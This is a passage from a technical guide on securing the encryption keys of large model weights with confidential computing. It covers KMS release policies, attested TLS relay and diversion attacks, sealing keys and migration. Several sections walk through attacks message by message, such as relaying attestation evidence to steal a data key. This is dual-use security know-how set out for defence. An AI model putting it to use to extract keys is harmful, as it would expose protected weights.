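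ReEncrypt moves a wrapped data key from one wrapping key to another, and it doesn't support attestation. Someone with permission to use it could move the data key to a wrapping key that has no attestation condition, then decrypt it there. Containment Chamber's Deny statement covers both ReEncrypt and Decrypt.

The explicit Deny is the best of the three because in AWS a Deny overrides every Allow, including one for the root user. Its remaining weakness is that anyone who can edit the key policy can remove it. Containment Chamber says that its administrators must not be able to decrypt, yet its template lets them replace the key policy. A developer can forbid all policy changes, though AWS Support can still restore the default policy at the owner's request.

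### Controls on changing the policy

A policy change can undo every other protection, so the developer should treat it like a change to the serving software and limit who can make it. AWS and Trustee don't enforce much of this by default. In the Confidential Containers guide, an administrator sets either of Trustee's policies with one command and the same private key, so the person who decides which machines are healthy can also decide which secrets they get.

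Trail of Bits recommends multi-factor authentication for critical operations on AWS keys. This makes stolen passwords less useful, but it doesn't stop a dishonest administrator from acting alone, because the administrator has both factors.

To require two-person approval, the developer can keep the policies in a version-controlled repository that accepts a change only after a second person has reviewed it. An automated job then applies the approved version, and only this job has the administrator's key or the AWS permission to edit the policy. The developer has to protect the job's configuration in the same way, or one person could change it to apply an unreviewed policy.

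The second person cannot tell from a new image hash, a string of 96 characters, whether the image is trustworthy. They should rebuild the image from source on a different machine and compare the hashes. They should also read every rule that can grant access, including IAM permissions and grants on AWS, because one permissive rule is enough to release the key.

Emergencies can make these procedures harder to follow, for instance when a verifier can't reach a chip maker's server and no machine can start. Anjuna handles this reasonably for certificate revocation checks. An operator can suspend the check for at most a week, the other certificate checks continue, and the system logs a warning at every attestation until the suspension ends. But an operator can renew the suspension by repeating the command before the week is over, so someone still has to read the warnings.

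Negative tests show whether the policy refuses what it should. NVIDIA's test, in which a client without a TEE asks for a secret, is a good start, but a policy that accepts every real TEE would also pass it. For the worked policy, the developer should write at least nine tests, each with one line false and the rest true, and check that the policy refuses every time. Compound lines need more tests, such as one for old firmware and one for old microcode. Trustee's policies are ordinary Rego files, so the developer can run them on saved claims with one value changed instead of keeping an outdated server.

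The tests should also include one with correct evidence, since a policy that refuses everything passes all the negative tests. Someone could write such a policy by accident from the Confidential Containers samples, which use "allow" as the result name in some places and "allowed" in others.

Automated scanners can help find AWS keys that lack an attestation condition, but they can miss some. Prowler's *KMS enclave key requires kms:RecipientAttestation conditions on sensitive actions* describes one such check. Prowler recognises an enclave's key by a tag, by the word "enclave" in its description, tags or aliases, or by an attestation condition already in the policy. If a developer names a key "llm-production", doesn't tag or describe it as an enclave key, and forgets the condition, Prowler skips it. Tagging each enclave key when it is created prevents this.

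A release policy can also keep accepting debug enclaves after testing ends. Anjuna's tutorial begins with a policy statement that accepts a PCR0 of all zeros, the value every Nitro Enclave reports in debug mode. If a developer later adds the production hash in a second statement without deleting the first, any debug enclave with the right role can still get the key.

The broker should log every refusal with the time, the machine, the requested secret and the policy line that failed. The client should get only a general error, because an attacker could use the details to work out what to change next. Refusals should be rare in normal operation. A group of them just after a new release probably means that someone forgot to add a hash, but refused requests from an unknown chip or for another model's key call for an investigation.

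The developer should repeat the negative tests after tightening a live policy. Trail of Bits notes that changes in KMS take time to spread through Amazon's systems, so KMS may briefly keep accepting an image whose hash the developer has just removed.

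## Delivering the key to the machine that was attested

A broker can apply a perfect release policy and still give the data key to an attacker. Valid evidence shows that an approved machine exists, but not that this machine is at the other end of the network connection. Suppose an attacker's laptop poses as a newly started inference VM and presents evidence it fetched from a real one. The developer's key server finds the evidence correct and sends the data key for the 1 TB model to the laptop.

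Evidence is signed data, so anyone who sees it can copy it. To tie it to a connection, the attested software has to put something in the report data that belongs to that connection and that an attacker can't reproduce. Attested TLS is the usual way to do this, but researchers found serious flaws in it in 2025 and 2026.

### Replay, relay and diversion

In a replay attack, the attacker records evidence and presents it again later. A fresh nonce prevents this.

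In a relay attack, the attacker passes the key server's nonce to an approved VM, which produces new evidence containing the nonce. The attacker then presents that evidence as their own.

In a diversion attack, the connection ends at a genuine TEE running approved software, but not on the machine the client wanted to reach. For model weights, that TEE could be in a server in the attacker's building, where they can attack the hardware. A list of approved chips prevents this kind of diversion but not a relay, in which the evidence comes from a chip on the list.

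The researchers treat relay and diversion as separate problems, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other. Press reports have blurred the distinction. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, for example, uses "diversion" for any silent redirection to a compromised machine.

### Before, during or after the handshake

A TLS 1.3 connection starts with a handshake. The client sends a ClientHello message with a nonce and a key share, gˣ. The server answers with its own key share, gʸ, and both sides compute the shared secret gˣʸ. The server then sends its certificate, a CertificateVerify message containing a signature over the messages so far, and a Finished message that confirms the keys. The client sends its own Finished message and can then send application data, such as a data key.

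The evidence can come at three points. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) lists the attacks that formal analysis has found for each.

| When the server attests | How the evidence reaches the client | Attacks found so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | The server obtains it in advance and presents it on later connections | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | The server produces it after the ClientHello, usually as part of its certificate | Relay and diversion |
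| After the handshake | The server sends it over the finished connection | None |

Attesting during the handshake looks attractive because the client knows what it is talking to before it sends any data. Several products worked this way, including Cocos AI (a platform for confidential computing on shared data) and Contrast (Edgeless Systems' software for confidential Kubernetes clusters).

### A relay attack, message by message

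Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain how an attacker could relay a connection to their own product, Cocos AI. Its server generates a new signing key pair for every connection and binds the evidence to it:

report data = SHA3-512(public key, nonce)

If the developer's key server used this protocol to send a data key to a VM, the attack would go as follows:

1. The key server sends a ClientHello with a nonce and its key share, gˣ. An attacker who controls the network intercepts the message.
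2. The attacker connects to an approved VM and forwards the nonce.
3. The VM generates its signing key pair, obtains evidence that covers the public key and the nonce, and returns both in a certificate.
4. The attacker steals the private half of the key pair from the VM.
5. The attacker sends the key server the VM's certificate and evidence, but with the attacker's own key share, gᵃ. The stolen key produces a correct CertificateVerify signature.
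6. The key server finds that the hardware signature, measurement, nonce and public key are all correct. It encrypts the data key under a secret derived from gˣᵃ, which the attacker also knows.

The VM's evidence is genuine throughout. It proves that the VM generated the signing key, but it doesn't cover the key share that determines who can read the connection.

Some designs let the attacker skip step 4. If the report data contains only the client's TLS nonce, the attacker can use their own signing key. They might still need a valid certificate for the server's name, but a client that relies on attestation alone would accept a self-signed one.

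### Seven bindings and three levels

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet modelled seven bindings in ProVerif in a paper accepted for the ESORICS 2026 security conference. The table combines their July slides with *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a September draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026).

| Binding | What the report data covers | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI system, according to the July slides |
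| 2 | A separate attestation nonce from the client | No named product |
| 3 | Early exporter, a value computed from the ClientHello | No named product |
| 4 | Server's public key | No named product |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | No named product |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated specification |
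| 7 | Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early version of a proposed internet standard |

For each binding, the researchers asked whether this statement always holds:

if a client accepts evidence E while using secret s, and the server produced E while using secret s′, then s = s′

They tested it for three secrets, each corresponding to what they call a binding level. Level 1 uses the shared secret gˣʸ. Level 2 uses the client's handshake traffic secret, which encrypts the client's Finished message. Level 3 uses the client's application traffic secret, which encrypts the data the client sends afterwards. A protocol that achieves level 3 also achieves the other two.

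In the attack above, the key server uses gˣᵃ and the VM uses a different secret, so the binding fails at level 1. All seven bindings are vulnerable to relay attacks. Adding the early exporter doesn't prevent them, presumably because the attacker can see the whole ClientHello and forward it unchanged.

According to Sardar and colleagues, attestation during the handshake can reach level 2 at most, because the order of the messages rules out level 3. The application traffic secret depends on every message up to the server's Finished, including the one that contains the evidence, so the server would need to know the final evidence before it could produce it.

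The model covers fresh Diffie-Hellman handshakes in which the server attests and only the server authenticates itself, but not connections that start from a previously shared key. It starts from a version of the protocol in which the researchers had already fixed earlier diversion attacks, so the relay attacks are in addition to those. The hardware's attestation key stays secret in the model, but the server's TLS signing key may leak.

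### Does the signing key leak in practice?

Miladinovic and colleagues accept the analysis but argue that their protocol is secure if the signing key never leaves the TEE. To relay a connection, an attacker would have to break the VM's memory isolation and intercept the network traffic. Since each connection uses a new key, the attacker would have to steal it during the handshake. They have an interest in defending their protocol, but this is a fair description of how difficult that theft would be.

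An attacker who can read a VM's memory at that moment could often wait for the data key to arrive and read that too. The leak still matters because someone who breaks into a poorly maintained VM could use its evidence to intercept a data key meant for a better-protected VM, and because some bugs might expose only the signing key.

The attacker may not need to read any memory if the key is predictable. Sardar and colleagues give the example of CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors. Some forms of the random-number instruction could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They don't claim that this broke any attested TLS product. But the hardware signs whatever report data the VM supplies, so valid evidence can't show that the VM's key is unpredictable.

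Another option is to keep the signing key away from most of the VM's software. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) describes this for AMD machines on Google Cloud. A small module called the SVSM runs inside the confidential VM at a higher privilege level than the guest's kernel. It generates the key and signs handshakes on request, so an attacker who reads all of the guest's own memory doesn't get the key. Google Cloud, where Kolga works, offers the feature in preview. Albers works for Fr0ntierX.

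They acknowledge that an attacker who controls the guest can still request signatures. That should be enough to complete handshakes for a fake server until someone removes the attacker. The SVSM therefore makes a relay attack shorter and easier to stop, but not impossible.

### Attesting after the handshake

The September draft tells developers to move to attestation after the handshake. One way to do this uses a TLS exporter, a function that lets both ends of a connection derive the same extra value from its secrets:

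1. The client and the VM complete an ordinary TLS handshake.
2. The VM derives the exporter value and puts a hash of it, together with the client's nonce, in the report data.
3. The VM sends the evidence over the connection.
4. The client derives the value itself and recomputes the hash. It sends the data key only if the two hashes match.

An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the VM, and the two connections have different exporter values. The VM attests only the values of its own connections, so it never produces evidence that matches the client's value, even if the attacker has stolen a signing key.

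The client can wait until attestation finishes before sending anything secret, as Kolga and Albers recommend. This addresses Miladinovic and colleagues' concern that the first application data would be sent before then.

Sending the evidence after the handshake protects the client only if the evidence covers a secret of the current connection. In the system that Kolga and Albers describe, the server makes a token at startup, binds it to its TLS public key, and sends the same token after every handshake. They say that this avoids relay attacks entirely, but their post also describes an attacker who steals the TLS key, copies the cached token, and impersonates the server. They also describe a stronger option that uses exporter values, but recommend the cached token for most deployments.

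### Advisories and withdrawals

The researchers first told a vendor about the flaw in October 2025. Sardar and colleagues list the responses since then, with severity scores out of 10.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Cocos AI publishes an advisory on the relay attack (7.8) |
| 26 March | CVE-2026-33697 appears for the same flaw (7.5) |
| 9–10 July | Privasys, which makes attested TLS software, acknowledges the flaw in two libraries |
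| 22 July | The Confidential Computing Consortium prototype goes into an archive |
| 23 July | The authors of a proposed standard for attested TLS withdraw it |
| 29 July | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory on relay attacks against Contrast (7.4) |
| 16 August | Cocos AI publishes two more advisories (9.1 each) |
| 24 August | Edgeless Systems publishes a second advisory on Contrast (9.0 to 10.0) |
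| 3–6 September | Privasys publishes seven advisories (6.3 to 7.4) and moves both libraries to attestation after the handshake |

CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel hardware. One of the August advisories weakens the company's defence that an attacker must first steal a key. On AMD hardware, the company's software could accept evidence with empty or missing report data. Such evidence isn't bound to any key, so an attacker may not need to steal one.

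In the researchers' own assessment, Contrast and Meta's AI system were still vulnerable in September. Version 6 of the draft, *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026), was published in August and had no formal standing in the Internet Engineering Task Force's publication process. The September text is version 28, so the list of affected products may well change again.

The case against attesting during the handshake is also weaker than the number of advisories suggests. The draft counts 14 published entries, but three describe the same Cocos AI flaw in different databases. The title of the most severe entry, the second for Contrast, refers to generated policies that miss some image substitutions. That sounds like an error in a release policy, which moving attestation out of the handshake wouldn't fix.

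The draft also compares severity scores and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The relay attack is serious, but the comparison is misleading because two of the physical attacks it lists have no score, and chip makers exclude such attacks from their threat models.

### Attesting first, then provisioning a secret

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that developers can avoid the flaw by reversing the order. An enclave first proves what it runs, then receives a shared secret, which it uses to authenticate its connections. A machine that never passed attestation lacks the secret, so it can't impersonate the enclave. Van Lare is an engineering vice-president at Anjuna, which sells software that works this way.

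This is a good design if the first delivery is safe, but the post doesn't explain how the secret reaches the enclave. Attested TLS failed to solve the same delivery problem. If Anjuna's software sent the secret over a connection with one of the seven bindings, an attacker could capture it through a relay and then authenticate as an approved enclave.

Van Lare also says that diversion to another machine becomes impossible because an impostor running identical software couldn't attest. This is too strong, since a stranger's own AMD server running the approved image could pass unless the release policy also checked which machine was requesting the key. If many enclaves share one secret, a leak from any of them would also let an attacker impersonate the others until the developer replaces the secret.

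### When the guest asks for the key

The formal analysis assumes that the attested machine is the TLS server, which is true when a developer connects to a VM and sends it the data key. With Trustee or a cloud key service, however, the guest opens the connection, so the attested machine is the client, a case the analysis does not cover.

A host can still try to relay. Suppose the guest doesn't check who the broker is:

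1. The host poses as the broker, and the guest connects to it.
2. The host connects to the real broker and receives a nonce.
3. The host passes the nonce to the guest, which returns evidence covering the nonce and its temporary public key.
4. The host forwards the evidence, and the real broker accepts it.
5. The broker sends its reply to the host.

If the broker relies on TLS to protect the data key, the host can read the key, because the TLS connection ends at the host. Wrapping the data key to the public key in the evidence prevents this, because the host and anyone else who handles the reply on its way to the guest get only ciphertext. The host can still discard the reply instead of forwarding it.

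Of the three cloud key services, only Google's lacks this protection and relies on TLS alone.

Wrapping fails in a few situations:

- The broker takes the public key from somewhere other than the verified evidence, or accepts evidence with empty report data, as Cocos AI's software did. The host can then substitute its own public key.
- The attacker can predict the guest's private key because the guest generated it with poor randomness.
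- The attacker steals the private key later. Anyone who recorded the wrapped reply can then decrypt it, unlike TLS 1.3 traffic, which stays secret if only the server's signing key leaks.
- The attacker's own machine satisfies the release policy.

The guest can reduce the third risk by generating a new key pair for each request and erasing it after use. Running the exchange inside TLS also helps, because someone who records the network traffic can't see the wrapped reply.

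*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares designs by which secret an attacker would have to copy to receive data elsewhere, and whether a stolen TLS credential would supply that secret. The table gives some of the results. RA-TLS puts attestation evidence in a TLS certificate, and HTTPA adds an attested channel on top of HTTPS.

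| Design | Secret the attacker must copy | Is it the TLS credential? | How long the binding lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with a certificate authority | Signing key for the TLS certificate | Yes | Long-lived |
| HTTPA | Private key that unwraps session secrets | No | Until the next renewal |
| Alibaba's confidential AI service | The server's key-negotiation key | No | Until the next renewal |
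| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The server's request-decryption key | No | Until the next renewal |
| TLSLatch, their own design | Temporary key for one TLS connection | No | One connection |

The Alibaba and Apple services wrap secrets to attested public keys, much as a key broker does, so stealing a service's TLS credential isn't enough to read the requests sent to it.

### Why the guest must recognise the broker

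Wrapping doesn't authenticate the sender of the reply, so a fake broker can still make the guest load a tampered model, as with Trustee.

A guest that gives evidence to anyone who requests it also makes relays easier. In the sequence above, the host got fresh evidence by passing on the real broker's nonce. This would be harmless if every broker wrapped its replies correctly, but any service that relied on TLS alone would release its secret to the host.

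The guest should therefore check the broker's TLS certificate, which the init-data can supply as in kvant's setup, before it produces any evidence.

### TLSLatch

Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch so that developers can bind evidence to a TLS connection without changing the application or the TLS library. It binds the evidence to the server's temporary key share, gʸ:

report data = H(server role, key-exchange group, gʸ)

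A program inside the confidential VM watches for outgoing ServerHello messages and attests a key share only if it belongs to a live connection on the same VM. On the client's machine, a second program lets the ClientHello through and holds back everything the client sends after that. The client computes the same hash from the ServerHello it received, and the second program releases the held messages only if the evidence matches. The connection then continues as normal TLS.

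In the relay described earlier, the attacker substituted their own key share, gᵃ. TLSLatch would not attest it because no connection on the VM used it. If the attacker forwarded gʸ instead, they couldn't compute the shared secret, even with a stolen signing key, because they would need the temporary private value y, which is useful for only one connection.

The key share is public, which conflicts with Sardar and colleagues' argument that only a binding with a shared secret can prevent relays. Gu and colleagues' argument seems sound under their assumptions, which include a trustworthy kernel, TLS library and observing program inside the VM. But it is a written proof, and nobody appears to have tested TLSLatch in ProVerif. TLSLatch also requires developers to switch off session resumption and early data, two TLS features that shorten the handshake.

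Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a VM using CSV, the TEE from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. A 1 KB request, larger than a wrapped data key, took 6.09 ms from a Linux client. Across Linux, Windows and macOS, TLSLatch added between 2.89 and 5.84 ms to ordinary TLS. Most of the overhead comes from producing the evidence, which took 3.37 ms on average. With 64 simultaneous connections, the server handled 271 requests per second.

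In a mutual mode, the client also attests its key share. This mode would suit a guest that requests a key from a broker running in another TEE. A 1 KB exchange took 8.88 ms in this mode, compared with 6.10 ms when only the server attested. Either delay is negligible for an inference server that then spends minutes loading weights. The results may differ on AMD or Intel hardware, which Gu and colleagues didn't test.

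TLSLatch also has a batch mode, which checks many connections with one piece of evidence and reached 2,894 requests per second. This mode is unsuitable for key release because it lets data through immediately, so an attacker would have the key before the check finished. It took 4.4 to 4.7 seconds on average to confirm the oldest connection in each batch.

### PRA-TLS

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to key release, in which the attested machine is the TLS client. The protocol is for Intel SGX, where a protected enclave runs inside an ordinary application. The enclave's evidence doesn't cover that application, so a malicious program could call a genuine enclave and misuse its results. PRA-TLS adds evidence about the application and the operating system, collected by a trusted background program.

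The protocol also has to stop a malicious application from using evidence from a clean machine. SGX lets two enclaves with the same signer derive the same secret key if they are on the same machine. The background program has its own enclave, which encrypts the verifier's nonce with this key, and the application's enclave checks the result. If the evidence came from another machine, the keys differ and the check fails.

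Sasaki and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, another program for analysing security protocols. Their analysis confirmed that the verifier accepts only fresh, unaltered evidence from the right machine. However, the model assumes that the TLS channel is secure, so it could not have revealed the flaw behind CVE-2026-33697. The proof covers the relay of evidence between machines, but not whether the TLS connection ends at the attested enclave.

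A PRA-TLS handshake took a median of 1,301 ms, compared with 2.758 ms for ordinary TLS. The ordinary handshake used a ready-made certificate, while PRA-TLS created a new one each time, and generating its RSA key alone took 171 ms. That delay would be too long for a service that opens many short connections, but it would be no problem for an inference server that requests its data key once at startup.

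## Sealing keys to hardware and carrying them through updates

An inference server that restarts has to get its data key again. On AMD's chips, nothing in protected memory outlives a VM, because even a VM started from the same image gets a new memory key, as Asad and colleagues explain. The server can repeat attestation with the broker, or it can use sealing, which means keeping a copy of the data key on its own disk, encrypted under a key that the hardware derives only for that machine and that software. After a restart, the server gets the same sealing key from its processor and decrypts the data key without contacting anyone.

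For the 1 TB model, the sealed file contains only the 32-byte data key, a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag. The weights stay encrypted under the data key.

### What goes into a sealing key

SGX, SEV-SNP and the new TDX interface all follow the same outline:

sealing key = KDF(secret in the chip, software identity, security versions, label)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns a secret and other values into a new key. Changing any input gives an unrelated key. The host can copy the sealed file, but it can't derive the key because it doesn't have the chip's secret. A virtual TPM, the software version of a security chip, instead encrypts the data key and returns it only if the machine booted as expected.

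| Platform | Root secret | Inputs the guest can choose | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | Secret in the processor | Hash of the enclave's code, or its signer and product number; security versions of the enclave and the processor; a 32-byte key ID | 128-bit key |
| SEV-SNP | Chip's attestation key, or a key from a migration agent | Launch measurement, guest policy, image ID, family ID, guest security version, TCB version, privilege level | 256-bit key |
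| TDX (2026 draft) | Secret of the platform | Launch and run-time measurements, signer, product number, owner and configuration IDs, security versions, a 32-byte salt | 128-bit or 256-bit key |
| Virtual TPM | Storage key inside the TPM | The data key, and the boot measurements required to get it back | Encrypted file, and later the data key |

The guest must supply the same inputs every time, so it stores the version numbers and the label, which aren't secret, next to the sealed file.

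An SGX enclave can tie its sealing key to either the hash of its code or its signer. If it picks the hash, only that exact code can derive the key. If it picks the signer, any enclave with the same signer and product number can derive the key, as long as its security version is at least as high as the key's. Version 8 can therefore read what version 7 sealed, but not the reverse. *egetkey.rs*, from the Oasis blockchain project, shows a typical request, in which the program names the seal key, passes a policy and hashes a context label. The code then stretches the processor's 128-bit key to 256 bits and returns it to the caller.

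On SEV-SNP, the kernel patch *virt* (Singh, 2022) added the Linux call SNP_GET_DERIVED_KEY and gave sealing as one of its uses. The call's list of inputs doesn't include the public key of whoever signed the image. A host could probably start its own VM with the developer's image ID and family ID, so a key bound only to those IDs would do very little to protect the weights.

The list also omits the init-data. In the worked release policy, only the init-data hash revealed the altered serving image, because both guests had the same launch measurement, a41c.... A sealing key bound to that measurement would also have been the same for both, so the altered image could have opened the sealed data key. To prevent this, the measured guest software should hash the init-data into the sealing key and block containers from making the raw call.

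The chip's attestation key also depends on the firmware version, through a hash chain. Before relying on a sealed file, a developer should test that it still opens after a firmware update.

A virtual TPM records the boot in registers, adding each component to a running hash much as SEV-SNP builds its launch measurement. The guest gives the TPM the data key and a set of register values, and after a restart the TPM returns the key only if its registers match those values. This works only if the TPM's own state survives the restart, and some virtual TPMs start empty each time. Whoever supplies the virtual TPM, commonly the cloud provider, can also access the data key.

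### What Intel TDX offers

Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)*, documentation for a network that runs AI workloads on TDX machines, says that TDX 1.5 has no native sealing and that the feature is expected in TDX 2.0. *Loose SEAL*, a proof of concept posted on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots, also says that TDX lacks sealing and suggests that Intel may have left it out because it is prone to replay attacks.

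Intel has since revised its specifications. The September 2025 edition of the base specification for the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs, already had a section on sealing (Intel, 2025). The May 2026 edition titles that section "Platform-Bound Sealing" (Intel, 2026). An April 2026 draft of the interface reference defines the request that a guest makes by calling TDG.MR.KEY.GET (Intel, 2026).

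The guest sets one bit for each identity to include in the key, and it is easy to choose the wrong ones. On TDX, the launch measurement typically covers the virtual firmware, while measurements of the kernel and later components go into run-time registers. If the developer selects only the launch measurement, the approved firmware could load any kernel, and that kernel would get the same key.

The draft also gives TDX a signer identity like SGX's. The developer signs a structure that lists the expected measurements, a product number and a security version. The module can evaluate this structure at any time, so the guest can wait until boot has finished and the run-time registers have stopped changing. A signer-based key can then cover the kernel as well as the firmware.

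The draft explicitly doesn't guarantee that future products will have these interfaces. It also isn't quite finished, since it allots 8 bytes to a 48-byte reference measurement. Intel lists a later edition from May as the current baseline. But the module on a rented server may not support the call even if the specification includes it, so the developer has to check on the machine. For now, it seems safer to plan as if TDX servers have no native sealing.

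### Borrowing a key from SGX

Every processor that supports TDX also supports SGX, according to *Loose SEAL*. Both projects use this to fill the gap, with a small SGX enclave on the host that derives keys for TDX guests. In Cocoon's version:

1. The guest generates a temporary key pair and gets a TDX report with the hash of the public key in its report data.
2. The host passes the report, the public key and a name for the requested key to the enclave.
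3. The enclave checks the report's authentication code. Only the processor that made the report can do this, so the check proves that guest and enclave share a machine.
4. The enclave derives the persistent key and encrypts it to the guest's public key.
5. It returns the ciphertext with a signed SGX quote that covers the hashes of the guest's public key and of the ciphertext.
6. The guest verifies the quote, compares the enclave's measurement with the expected value and decrypts the key.

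If the guest skipped the comparison in step 6, the host could substitute its own enclave and give the guest a key that the host knows.

Cocoon publishes the formula for step 4, where ‖ means joining the values end to end:

persistent key = SHA-256(sealing key ‖ TDX information hash ‖ TDX TCB hash ‖ SHA-256(key name))

| Input | Size | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| SGX sealing key | 16 bytes | Another processor, or any change to the helper's code |
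| TDX information hash | 48 bytes | Another guest image or configuration |
| TDX TCB hash | 48 bytes | Another version of the TDX module or firmware |
| Hash of the key name | 32 bytes | Another purpose, such as a wallet instead of a disk |

The output is 32 bytes long. Only the first input is secret, so the result is no stronger than a 128-bit key, which is still ample.

Cocoon gives the third input too little attention. It warns that the key is lost for good if the processor fails, but the formula implies that a routine update of the TDX module would also lose the key, even if the guest is unchanged. The second input could cause problems later, because Intel's newer report versions add an identifier for the individual VM to the structure that this hash covers. If the helper accepted those reports, it would presumably derive a different key at every start.

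*Loose SEAL* leaves out the TCB hash and uses only the launch measurement and the four run-time registers, so its keys survive a module update. *Loose SEAL* also considers dropping the launch measurement if an update changes it. That would be a mistake, because the firmware covered by the launch measurement writes the first entries in the run-time registers. Without that measurement, a host could start its own firmware and have it write whatever values the helper expects.

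Neither helper suits a typical cloud customer. An SGX enclave can't run inside a TDX guest, so it has to run beside the guest on the host, and *Loose SEAL* reports no known way to make a cloud provider place both on one machine. The method is for companies that rent or own whole servers.

### An update in the running example

Suppose the approved guest has launch measurement a41c... and has sealed the data key for version 2 of the model to its exact code. The developer then patches the kernel, and the rebuilt guest has the measurement 5d08.... On the same chip:

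K_old = KDF(chip secret, a41c...)
K_new = KDF(chip secret, 5d08...)

The new guest derives K_new and tries to open the sealed file, but authentication tag verification fails. The file is undamaged, and the old guest could still open it.

| Way out | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seal to the signer | A platform with a signer identity | Other images from the same signer can open the file |
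| Hand the key from the old version to the new | Both versions running at once | A crash before the handover leaves the new version without the key |
| Fetch the key from the broker | A reachable broker that accepts the new measurement | No start while the broker is down |

With signer-based sealing, the old guest seals the data key in a file under security version 7. The new guest, at version 8, derives the key for version 7, opens the file and seals the data key again under version 8. The old guest can't open the new file, but the host may have kept a copy of the old one, which contains the same data key. If the update fixed a flaw that lets an attacker take over the guest, the host can start the old guest with the old file and exploit the flaw to get the data key. Raising the security version protects only secrets that the old version never had, so the developer would also need a new data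 key for any weights released after the fix.

In a handover, the old and new guests attest to each other, and the old one sends the data key over the resulting connection. The new guest then seals the key under its own measurement. The old guest must be able to verify that the new measurement, 5d08..., is approved, for example by checking a statement signed by the developer. It should also reject any version lower than its own, since the host could otherwise request a handover back to a flawed release.

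Intel specifies a similar procedure for service VMs, which are helpers bound to other confidential VMs. The old service VM and its replacement exchange quotes and each apply a policy. They agree on a session token, and the old service VM then approves the replacement for each VM it serves. Once this succeeds, the host can no longer use the old service VM with those VMs.

With a virtual TPM, the old guest can pass the data key to the new one without both running at the same time. Before rebooting, the old guest calculates the register values that the new image will produce and seals the key to them. If the calculation is wrong, the new guest can't unseal the key.

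The broker is the best choice for weights because the developer has to approve 5d08... there anyway so that replacement servers can start. The updated guest then needs only one more request. The sealed file was a copy, so nothing is lost when it becomes unreadable. The problem is harder for Cocoon because it derives payment wallets from its sealed keys, and a wallet key may exist nowhere else. For its workers, it suggests using a key that their owner also knows.

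### Returning an old sealed file

Sealing proves that approved software wrote the file on this machine, but not that the file is the latest. The host stores the sealed file and can keep every earlier copy. Suppose it saves the whole disk while the server runs version 1 of the model, then restores that disk after the switch to version 2. The chip derives the same sealing key as before, the tag is correct, and the server loads version 1.

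Cocoon says that its design prevents replay attacks because each request uses a new public key. This protects the exchange between guest and helper, but it doesn't stop the host from restoring data that the guest encrypted earlier.

One remedy is a counter that can only go up, which TPMs provide:

1. The counter stands at 7, and the sealed file contains the data key and the number 7.
2. To replace the data key, the guest writes a new file containing 8 and then raises the counter to 8.
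3. At startup, the guest compares the two numbers and rejects the file if its number is lower than the counter's.

If the server crashes in the middle of step 2, the file is at 8 and the counter is at 7. The guest should accept a file that is one ahead of the counter and then raise the counter to match, or a power cut could lock the guest out.

With a derived sealing key, only the guest's own code enforces this comparison. An attacker who takes over an old, flawed guest can skip it, because the chip derives the key regardless of the counter's value. A TPM is stronger because it can return the data key only if the counter has the required value. But a virtual TPM keeps its counter in saved state, and if the host can restore an older copy of that state, it can roll back the counter along with the file.

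The other remedy is to keep the current version number outside the host's control. *Loose SEAL* points to ROTE, a protocol in which enclaves on several machines store counters for one another, so a host would have to roll back enough of them at once. A developer could also run a small service that signs the current version number together with the guest's nonce. The service needs a signing key but no data keys, so someone who broke into it could pass off an old version as current but couldn't use anything stored there to decrypt the weights. Both approaches bring back the need for a network connection at startup, and a server that can reach the developer could request the key directly instead.

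### Moving to another machine

A file sealed with a key derived from one chip cannot be opened on another, so if the host replaces a failed processor, the server has to go to the broker. SEV-SNP's alternative root key partly avoids this because a migration agent can supply the same root on a new machine, but the developer then has to trust the agent with everything sealed under that root.

Live migration moves a running VM with the data key already in its memory. *TDX Live Migration*, a set of technical notes, describes how this works when neither host may read the VM. Each machine runs a migration service in a separate confidential VM.

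1. The destination host creates an empty VM to receive the state.
2. The two migration services check each other's evidence against a policy covering VM attributes, security versions and protocol versions.
3. The services exchange session keys. The TDX modules use these with AES-GCM to encrypt everything that crosses the network.
4. The source copies memory pages while the VM continues to run, and sends changed pages again.
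5. The source stops the VM and sends its processor state and the remaining changes.
6. The destination starts the VM, possibly before every page has arrived.

The move is invisible to the VM. To prevent two live copies, Intel's *TD Migration Application Binary Interface (ABI) Reference* (2026) includes an abort token, which the destination uses to give up its copy so that the source can safely resume.

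For an inference server, the benefit is small. The procedure moves the VM's memory and processor state, while most of the weights are in GPU memory, so the server would probably have to load them again.

Migration also bypasses the release policy. The broker checked the first machine's chip against its list of approved servers, but the broker plays no part in the move. The published description of the migration policy doesn't mention a list of chips, so the data key could end up in a building the developer never approved. Intel has the destination's module recalculate the hash of the bound services when a VM arrives. Later evidence is therefore accurate even if both migration services were malicious, but the data key has already moved by then.

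The simplest defence is a release policy that requires the guest to be non-migratable, an attribute that TDX includes in its evidence. A developer who needs migration should approve the exact migration service and its policy as carefully as the inference image. Intel also lists a December 2025 document on platform ownership endorsements, which let a remote party establish who physically controls a machine. A migration policy that required the destination machine to have an approved owner would help prevent migration to unapproved buildings.

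### When sealing is worth it for weights

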